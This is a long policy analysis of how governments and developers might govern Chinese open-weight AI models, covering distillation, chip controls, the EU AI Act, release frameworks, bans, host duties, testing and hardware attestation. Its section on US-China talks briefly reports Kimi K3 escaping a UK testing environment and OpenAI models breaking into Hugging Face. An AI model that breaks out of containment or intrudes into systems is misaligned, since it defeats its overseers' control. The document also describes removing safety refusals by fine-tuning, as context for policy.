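American developers can also try to prevent distillation, in which competitors train their own models on the outputs of American ones. In September, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. Both companies say they now detect and disrupt such activity.

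Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance, which it attributes to changes in the model's architecture. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute. Anthropic can see patterns in its customers' requests but not Moonshot's training data, and it has a commercial interest in the accusation. Both accounts could be partly true, since a developer can improve a model's architecture and also distil.

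There is some evidence that the countermeasures work. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but did not, and one person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. The chip rule could delay the model further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later. If Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power, it expects the time between its main releases to grow from six months to a year or more. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around mid-2027.

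These accounts come from unnamed people, and most of the delays are forecasts. GLM-5.5 was probably already late when the chip rule took effect on 19 November, in which case the rule can't have caused the whole delay. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mainly slows the later training that improves an existing model, while chip limits affect the long first stage of training that a new flagship needs.

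Developers are also adapting. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs as well as models three or four times the size. Moonshot has tried to rent more computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. According to etnet's summary of the Reuters report, it has also begun to distil models from Google and Meta because getting data from Anthropic and OpenAI has become harder. Distillation controls are therefore only as effective as those on the least protected capable model, since every developer can distil from it.

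### Whether fewer releases would make AI safer

Delaying new flagship models would give defenders more time. Suppose a Chinese developer's flagship is four months behind the best closed model at release, and closed models keep improving steadily. If the developer releases a flagship every six months, the lag grows from four months to ten before the next release and averages seven months. With a release every 12 months, the lag grows to 16 months and averages ten. The benefit is smaller if the developer publishes improved versions in between, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.4.

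Even if the chip rule slows releases, it gives developers no reason to improve their safety practice, because it applies to a company based on where it or its parent has its headquarters. Z.ai, which held back GLM-5.3 to test it, needs the same permission as a developer that does no testing.

A longer wait could still improve testing. Concordia AI published its assessment of DeepSeek's V4 Pro more than three months after the model's release, and a slower schedule would allow time to finish such assessments before release. But safety tests also use computing power, and a developer that is short of it may cut tests before it cuts training. Nobody has published evidence on which effect is stronger. Comparing Z.ai's documentation for GLM-5.5 with its documentation for GLM-5.3 would be a first step.

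The Montreal Protocol instead exempted countries outside the treaty that met its requirements anyway. BIS says it will consider requests from existing data centres case by case. BIS could grant permission more readily to customers that run and publish tests for dangerous capabilities. A tool for slowing rivals would then also reward safety, although officials who mainly want to keep China behind would probably oppose the change.

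Denial may also lose its effect over time. Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed by VOA, called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Huawei's chips can sustain long training runs. Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei to use its chips, while Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on Nvidia chips abroad. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks China's developers could end up less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. If so, the United States would have gained a year or two but lost much of its influence over what came afterwards.

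### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is meant to change a developer's conduct rather than its capacity. It applies to companies anywhere in the world that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, which can include offering it as a free download. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

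Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties only if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and the weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. A licence that demands a share of hosts' revenue, as Alibaba has asked for, probably doesn't qualify. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Tse and colleagues confirm that an open licence does not remove these duties.

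The European threshold is a tenth of the one in China's draft and in California's SB 53. The largest Chinese models, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, are currently above the European threshold and below the other two, so European law would require tests of models that the Chinese draft's computing threshold would not cover. The European threshold is only a presumption. A provider can argue that its model is less dangerous than its computing power would indicate, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

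The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This later deadline applies to DeepSeek's R1 but not to GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.

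A voluntary code of practice describes how companies can meet the requirements. Özcan and colleagues observe that, because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the code encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, documentation, and warnings to the people who will build on the model. They also mention reports that Mistral committed to the code in 2025. A year later Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, so committing to the code doesn't guarantee good practice.

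A European fine threatens a company most if it earns money in Europe or has assets there. Alibaba sells cloud services around the world and would have a lot to lose. A start-up that gives its weights away and has no European office could ignore a fine for some time, though doing so might make it harder to win European business customers later. A developer can also exclude EU users in its licence, as Tencent does for Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model from 2024. This may help Tencent legally, but it doesn't stop anyone in Europe from downloading a copy.

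So far, the best signs of European influence on developers are indirect, such as OpenAI's renewed attention to manipulation and DeepSeek's use of nearly the same risk categories. These are consistent with the Brussels effect, but other explanations are possible. The clearest evidence would be a Chinese provider submitting a safety evaluation, or changing a release worldwide, because the Commission asked it to. A change to its European service alone would not benefit people elsewhere.

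### Standards for publishing weights

Laws that require an evaluation need some agreement on what a good one looks like. For an open-weight model, testing the version that the developer publishes isn't enough, because other people can change it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI and Z.ai, sets out a more demanding process:

1. Before training, estimate how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. Research suggests that this gap grows with a model's size.
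2. Attack a copy of the finished model as an outsider could, by fine-tuning it on harmful material, editing its weights and giving it tools.
3. Compare the altered copy with what people can already do using other models and ordinary tools.
4. Place the model in a green, yellow or red zone according to the risk that remains.
5. Repeat the relevant tests if the training data, tools or form of release change.

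A developer can move a green model straight to full release if even its altered versions carry an acceptable risk. A yellow model needs additional precautions or restricted access, and the developer must suspend the release of a red one. Ordinary tests of a model's answers show only the minimum harm it could do if misused. Attacking a copy gives a better estimate of the worst case, although an attacker may still find a method that the developer didn't try.

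The second step goes further than DeepSeek's policy appears to require. OpenAI took this step with gpt-oss, so it is practical at least for a company with OpenAI's resources.

Of the possible safeguards, Tse and colleagues put the most trust in filtering the training data. Someone who downloads a model can remove its learned refusals but can't restore knowledge it never acquired. In recent studies they cite, filtered models resisted harmful fine-tuning much better than models that developers had tried to fix after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. Methods for making a trained model forget something have worked poorly by comparison. In one case, researchers recovered the supposedly forgotten knowledge by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

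Filtering has limits too. A model that never learned a dangerous procedure can still follow one that a user pastes in or that it finds online. Researchers also can't yet reliably tell which training material produces which ability. This is especially a problem for cyberattacks, because a model that writes excellent software has already learned much of what an attacker needs. Xiaojian Li, the founder of Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive cyber material was a good balance of cost and effect but "not perfect".

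Tse and colleagues also recommend staged release for some models, citing Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 as an example. Early access for trusted testers can reveal a problem while the developer can still act on it. But early access achieves little if the publication date is fixed in advance, because testers who find something serious need to be able to stop the release.

The framework leaves the hardest decision, whether to release a model's weights, to developers' judgement. It sets no numerical limit. Developers are meant to weigh four things together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how well society can withstand the harm. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country with strong cyber defences and unacceptable in one without them. But a developer can't publish weights only for well-defended countries. A cautious developer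 would base the decision on the countries least able to protect themselves, which would delay many more releases.

Tse and colleagues also recommend lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. As with DeepSeek's levels, a model can then become easier to release because its competitors have improved. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, and want developers to review their thresholds regularly. Özcan and colleagues propose a stricter principle, that developers should release a model openly only with credible evidence that they can effectively reduce its risks. Since most safeguards are easy to remove, that principle would probably block some releases that a comparison with existing models would allow.

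No developer has to follow either proposal. Z.ai helped write the framework, a notable change for a company that had missed its Seoul deadline, but the framework is a general guide for developers and sets no penalty for ignoring it. Governments could give it more force. If China's commerce ministry required tests on an altered copy for the automatic licence for open-source models, a registration procedure would become a real safety check. The European Commission could also ask providers of open-weight models with systemic risk for such tests.

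### Talks between the United States and China

An agreement between the United States and China could cover nearly all the developers that matter and answer the complaint that one side's restraint only helps the other. The two governments had already committed to keeping humans in command of nuclear weapons. In September 2026, they launched a consultation framework and a crisis communication line for advanced AI, according to The News' *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry*. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reported that in mid-October they were still working out how to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

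Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details, while China's account was that both countries should keep AI under human control, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

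None of this yet restricts the release of a model. An incident channel can still be useful, because it lets one government explain an attack by a runaway AI agent before the other mistakes it for a deliberate act. Several incidents from the summer of 2026 are the kind it might cover. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a UK AISI testing environment, though it did not try to enter other companies' websites.

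The channel would work less well for open-weight models. If an altered copy of GLM-5.3 run by someone in a third country caused an incident, Washington and Beijing might not know who was responsible or even which model it was. Each government would also have to decide whether to report an embarrassing incident that the other had not noticed.

A more ambitious agreement could commit both countries to require testing before release for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. They could start from 10^26 operations, the threshold that California's law and China's draft already use. Compliance would be easier to check for open-weight models in one respect, because each side could download the other's models and repeat the tests. But no Chinese model has reached 10^26, so that threshold would at first bind only American companies, and Washington might reject it for that reason.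 A threshold of 10^25 would spread the burden more evenly.

### Where the instruments conflict

Denying chips to China can make agreement harder. BIS published its rule in the same month as the Shenzhen talks. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should accept limits on its developers while the United States is trying to hold them back, and Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's work suggests that testing norms weaken if people see them as part of that effort. The leaders still met and discussed AI, so the rule did not end the talks. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and the Treasury secretary was among those who announced results from Shenzhen. The administration evidently believed that it could restrict chips and still pursue an agreement. It could use the rule as leverage by offering licences in return for safety commitments, but only if it were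 willing to relax some of the restrictions.

Chip limits may also encourage open releases. Chinese start-ups publish weights partly because they lack the chips to serve all their customers themselves. The American rule covers computing power provided to Chinese companies for any large use, apart from certain recommendation systems, so it can restrict Moonshot from running Kimi models for foreign customers as well as from training new ones. If Moonshot gives the weights to an American or European host, that host can run the models on the same chips without having a Chinese company as its customer. A rule intended to protect American security could therefore lead developers to rely more on publishing weights and less on hosted services, where they can monitor misuse.

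China's draft would have the opposite effect for the largest models, because foreigners could use them through an app without a licence, which would preserve monitoring. But according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), installing a covered model abroad would count as an export. The many European businesses that want their data to stay in Europe would have to wait for a licence, send their data to the developer's servers, or choose a model whose weights were already public. Closing the weights would also end the independent testing on private servers that has provided much of the evidence about Chinese models.

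American policy on distillation conflicts with American enthusiasm for open models. Anthropic can block an account that asks Claude millions of suspicious questions. But once Meta publishes the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, as it has said it will, a Chinese developer could ask its own copy the same questions without anyone seeing them. The US government would need a new export control to close that gap, because the one BIS has just removed did not cover published weights.

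## Instruments that act on importers, hosts and users

A country that imports open-weight models has authority over its own agencies, companies and data centres, and it can repair the systems that attackers might target. It can't change how the developers trained the models, and it can't recall the copies. Most rules also affect only law-abiding companies, although criminals can download the same files.

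### Which models governments have barred

Most existing bans cover government workers' use of DeepSeek. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked the service on their computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* (2026) reports that Belgium, Italy and Taiwan also forbid officials to use it, and that Canada, the Czech Republic, India and the Netherlands restrict civil servants' use of it. Several US states also acted early. One state order, described in Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), applied to anyone on the state's wireless networks.

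The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went further in an order dated 24 July 2026 but published only in October. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek products and remove any they have. The order also covers other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's technology. The War Department and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders with narrower definitions, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

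DHS gave data security as its main reason. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) lists the department's concerns: DeepSeek's servers are in China, its service collects personal data, officials' prompts could reach the Chinese government, and the models might contain malware. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that some of these privacy concerns could also apply to American models.

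The published reasons for the DHS order don't include a failure to test for dangerous capabilities, so the order gives DeepSeek little incentive to test more. The secretary of homeland security must review the order every year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). DHS could then consider DeepSeek's new release policy, but better tests for biological risks wouldn't resolve a complaint about servers in China.

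Data security is also a weaker reason to avoid the weights than to avoid DeepSeek's own service, since an agency can run a copy without sending anything to China. The order doesn't mention such copies separately. Tamindir's *DeepSeek, ABD Devlet Kurumlarında Yasaklandı* (2026) reports that the technology site The Register and Katie Moussouris, head of the company Luta Security, both think the order covers such copies, which Moussouris considers excessive. It is also unclear whether the order covers every program written with DeepSeek's help.

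A ban of this kind does almost nothing to prevent misuse. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. Three South Korean ministries had blocked DeepSeek about 19 months earlier to prevent leaks from their own offices, but the block did not affect what an outsider could do with a copy.

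### The American debate about wider restrictions

The two committees want to extend the federal ban to all Chinese-developed models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the ban would cover government systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Organisations also couldn't use federal cybersecurity grants to buy the models.

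The committee chairmen compare Chinese AI with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove and replace. They admit models would be harder to trace because a company can adapt one, rename it and build it into another product.

The administration has considered milder measures. In July they included purchasing limits and security warnings, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). By November officials were discussing whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb, for example, would have to state on its website that it uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. A government website had also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

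Another option is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which mainly restricts exports to the companies on it, though ChinaTechNews describes it as a way to block American access to Chinese models. Z.ai is already listed, but the American coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have integrated its models, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that, as of mid-October, the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation.

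Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations have signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare. Nvidia has a commercial interest here, because American companies that run Chinese models need chips. Chatham House objects that a British ban would fall hardest on companies that can't afford the largest American laboratories' fees. It cites an estimate by the venture capital firm a16z that 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

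Lawmakers could also make it illegal to download and deploy the models. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that a source at a Chinese laboratory raised this possibility. Such a law would probably deter companies with lawyers and auditors.

Just Security suggests using the Commerce Department's existing powers over foreign technology, which could bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to services in China. There are two precedents:

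- In 2024 the department banned products from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky because Russian law could force it to help the intelligence services. How well the software worked made no difference.
- In January 2025 it banned a category of technology for internet-connected vehicles from any supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.

A rule like the one on vehicles could restrict particular models for particular uses based on test results. It would be more closely tied to safety than a ban based only on a company's nationality, although equally risky American models would remain legal.

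### Duties on hosts and on companies that modify models

Hosts can see their customers' requests and are far fewer than the users, which makes them a practical target for rules. They currently promise little about the safety of the models they host. According to Just Security, a major cloud provider has publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model only once, when Microsoft made that claim about DeepSeek's R1 in 2025. Microsoft now states in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves risk and safety evaluation to the customer.

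A government could require hosts to test the models they offer, filter requests, keep records and close abusive accounts. This would restore much of the control that a developer gives up by publishing weights, but only over people who use the models through a host. American proposals to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models would be less effective than a duty covering all models, because an altered copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss can be just as harmful.

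Developers also have some influence over hosts. Under Kimi K3's licence, a company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before offering K3 commercially. Moonshot could use these agreements to require monitoring. But customers might never see the terms, so a government that wanted to rely on them would need to make hosts publish the safety provisions.

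Websites that distribute weights, such as Hugging Face, are harder to regulate in this way. They could remove copies that uploaders advertise as never refusing requests, but people could still share those files elsewhere. According to an earlier article in Just Security, export controls would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access and do little about domestic misuse. A single approved user could still pass the file on.

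Companies that modify a model pose another problem, because the most dangerous changes can be very small. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers compromised a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. It was a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune, so the weakness isn't limited to open weights. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant, and removing refusals takes far too little computing power to count.

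Lowering the threshold would cover every company that fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions. A rule based on what the company does with its model might work better. The US Treasury has proposed such a rule for investment in foreign AI companies, after concluding that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold" can now identify advanced models. As Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) explains, a company that extends the abilities of someone else's model would count as a developer unless it used the model only internally and for non-commercial purposes. A safety law could similarly require anyone who sells or publishes a modified model to repeat a short set of safety tests.

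Gomes also points to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software. A business that substantially modifies a product or sells it under its own name can be liable for defects even if it is not at fault. Free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. This liability gives sellers a financial reason to test their products, but it has little effect on someone who modifies a model to commit a crime.

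### Tests that apply to every model

Just Security proposes that the American government test models, publish the results and turn the tests into a common standard. The standard would apply to models of any size, open or closed, American or foreign. It would test how easily people can get around a model's refusals, whether hidden instructions can hijack it, whether text in a prompt can redirect it, whether it contains back doors, and whether its answers promote a hostile state's ideology.

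CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), can already publish such standards but can't make them compulsory, though they can become binding later. For example, NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive government information began as advice and is now a condition of defence contracts. Just Security expects cloud companies and large customers to adopt a standard for AI models first, followed by federal purchasers. It estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a strong testing programme at CAISI.

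Writing in Just Security, a former State Department official proposes publishing test results quickly because of past delays. The official recalls that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release but the results stayed inside the government for months. The British and American test of Kimi K3 took days. The official also wants close allies to run such tests jointly and regularly, which would make it harder for Beijing to dismiss the results as protectionism.

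The proposed standard is limited as a safety measure because four of its five tests mainly concern whether a model is secure for its users. A model could resist hijacking, contain no back doors and still be excellent at writing attack code for someone who has removed its refusals. To protect everyone else, the standard would also need to test altered copies for dangerous capabilities.

The other weakness is the test of ideology. Just Security reports that even locally hosted Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions, and that CrowdStrike found R1 up to 50% more likely to write seriously insecure code when a prompt touched on sensitive political topics. Insecure code is a measurable defect in any model, but agreement with "a foreign adversary" means different things in Washington and Jakarta. The same article also calls for "degrading" China's AI developers. Beijing could easily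 argue that the standard wasn't neutral. Publishing the security results separately from the political ones would make them more useful to other countries.

Tests also can't rule out every problem. The House committees warn that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, replies that this is probably true of AI systems from any country.

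### What an alternative would have to match

If a government wants companies to stop using a model, it helps to offer them an alternative. The House committees found that the United States has no open-weight model with the price and performance that customers want. They propose a national programme with public computing power, shared testing facilities and "lawful access" to leading American models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September that Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

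The price gap between American and Chinese models is smaller for companies that run models themselves than for those that buy hosted services. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, but that figure is for hosted services. Open weights from either country may be free to download, so a company running its own model has to compare how well each one does the job, how many chips it needs and what its licence allows. American open weights could also provide the "full flexibility" that Airbnb told the committees it got from open models.

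Alternatives already exist, including Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron, Reflection AI's Beam and Mistral's models. Earlier download data suggested that Nemotron and gpt-oss compete well at moderate sizes. Alternatives as capable as GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 are scarce, though Meta's promised release of Muse Spark 1.2 may reduce the shortage.

An alternative from a friendly country isn't necessarily safer. Mistral, for example, received a poor safety grade. An alternative may also be built on a Chinese model, as K2 Think from the United Arab Emirates is, according to Mondaq. Governments could require the developers they support to meet certain conditions, for example by filtering training data and testing altered copies of a model before release. Without such conditions, a programme to match the best Chinese models would give attackers another capable model to download.

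### Does restriction push use out of sight?

Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative pushes people to private copies, foreign services or illegal workarounds, where nobody can monitor them.

Two pieces of evidence for this come from other kinds of restriction. In a 2025 survey by the research company Gartner, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey shows that some staff evade workplace bans, but it doesn't compare use before and after a ban, and the prohibited tools could include ChatGPT. Gomes also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This is good evidence that people evade chip controls, but it doesn't show that the controls failed to reduce the total supply, or that companies would hide their use of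 a banned model.

Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, but told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", although no ban required it to. This example counts against the idea that restrictions always drive use underground. It is also consistent with Gomes's emphasis on alternatives, because Cursor's owner, SpaceX, makes its own Grok models, which gives Cursor an option that most start-ups lack.

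Private copies were already hidden before any restriction. A ban on hosting would probably increase the hidden share, since a company that wanted to keep using the same model would have to run it privately.

A ban can reduce total risk even if it increases hidden use. Suppose 100 companies use a Chinese model through monitored hosts, and after a ban 70 switch to an approved model while 30 run private copies. Ignoring any risk from the approved model, the ban increases total risk only if each hidden user is more than 3.3 times as risky as a monitored one. If a better alternative persuades 90 to switch, each hidden user would have to be more than ten times as risky. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones. Researchers could get closer to real figures by comparing unauthorised use at federal agencies that offered staff a substitute for DeepSeek with unauthorised use at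 agencies that didn't.

Gomes concedes that some restrictions reduce real risks, especially for extreme capabilities. The argument is most convincing for small companies and individual employees, who have strong reasons to save money and face few inspections. It matters least for attackers, who were already avoiding supervision.

### Chips that can prove what they run

Gomes's preferred solution is hardware attestation, in which a chip produces a signed record that others can use to check what it has been running. One proposal, FlexHEG, would put AI chips in a tamper-proof enclosure with an extra processor that checks compliance with agreed rules. A company could then prove that a training run stayed below a certain size without revealing its data. Gomes suggests three rules to begin with:

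1. Training runs above a set size must leave a signed record of the computing power and chips used.
2. The most capable models may run only as registered copies on chips with attestation.
3. Chips must report regularly that they are complying, and lose some of their abilities if they don't.

The rule on training records has the same gap that Gomes criticises in European law, because removing a model's refusals takes so little computing power that it would fall below almost any threshold. The rule on registered copies could catch an attacker, but under it the most capable models would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense, since people couldn't freely run them. Gomes also mentions limits on computing work without attestation, but a limit strict enough to prevent a few minutes of fine-tuning would hinder a lot of ordinary research.

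Existing chips are another problem because they will work for years without attestation. Gomes compares their gradual replacement to the phase-out of CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. But an attacker with a few old chips may be able to do more each year as models become more efficient. According to figures Gomes cites, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

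Protected areas on existing processors can already provide some attestation, but using them is considerably slower. Most of them work on general-purpose processors, and in tests with DeepSeek models, graphics chips were on average 12 times as fast. Machines without an internet connection could use licences that the chip checks locally and the owner renews from time to time.

The same controls could let a government spy on lawful computing or shut it down. Gomes would require approval from several authorities for any shutdown, tamper-evident records for independent audits, and rules that expire unless governments renew them. These precautions would need wide agreement, and so would the scheme itself, because attestation on Nvidia chips alone wouldn't cover DeepSeek's next main model, which the company plans to train on Huawei chips. American chip controls may make a worldwide system harder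 to build by pushing Chinese developers towards Huawei.

### Repairing systems before attackers catch up

Defence is useful whichever model an attacker has. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that American policy focuses too much on denying others chips and too little on the places where people encounter AI, such as cloud services, identity checks and monitoring tools. After Anthropic demonstrated Mythos to members of Congress, the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) said federal agencies urgently needed to use advanced American models to find and patch flaws.

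How much the lag helps depends on how fast organisations install updates. Suppose a closed model finds a set of flaws, software companies take two months to publish fixes, and an equally capable open-weight model appears after four months. Organisations then have two months to install the fixes. If they update every six months, on schedules spread evenly over the year, only a third will install them in time, whereas all of them will if they update monthly. A rule requiring hospitals and utilities to install urgent fixes within a month could therefore protect them more than another month of lag would.

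Not every organisation can use the best defensive models. In July, Mondaq reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was available only to approved American institutions. Organisations elsewhere that want to look for flaws themselves may need an open-weight model, and a ban on Chinese models could remove their most capable option.

Companies also need protection from the models they run. DoorDash told the House committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks the files for alterations, and uses overlapping safeguards. These precautions make sense for a model from any country.

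### One company and one attacker

A hypothetical American company with 400 employees makes scheduling software for clinics. It downloads a medium-sized DeepSeek model, fine-tunes it on old customer questions and runs it on its own servers. An attacker downloads the same model, fine-tunes it to remove its refusals and runs it on similar machines.

| Instrument | Effect on the company | Effect on the attacker |
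|---|---|---|
| Bans and procurement rules | None at present, unless it does federal work. A general ban on deployment would probably make it switch | Almost none, since the attacker is already breaking the law |
| Duties on hosts and modifiers | A host duty wouldn't apply. A duty to retest modified models would, if it sold access to the model | None while the attacker uses private machines |
| Public tests | They help it choose a model and reassure its customers | They may help the attacker choose a model too |
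| Supported alternatives | It may switch if the alternative works as well on the same servers | The attacker can alter the alternative as well |
| Hardware attestation | It would have to comply once it bought new chips | Possibly some, but old chips would avoid it |
| Defence | Its own systems become harder to attack | More attacks fail |

If the company supplied scheduling software to a civilian federal agency under the usual contract terms, it would have to check whether it or its subcontractors had used DeepSeek in that work. It would have to report any use within three business days of finding it, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), and stop using DeepSeek for the contract. The order wouldn't apply to Qwen, even if Qwen were no safer.

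An attacker who wanted to run a larger model, such as Kimi K3, would probably have to rent servers, and a host required to check customers and watch for abuse might notice. The new American rule on data centres already requires customer checks, but only to find large Chinese customers. An attacker who rented a few dozen chips would be far below its threshold, so a safety rule would need to cover much smaller customers and require hosts to monitor how they use the chips.
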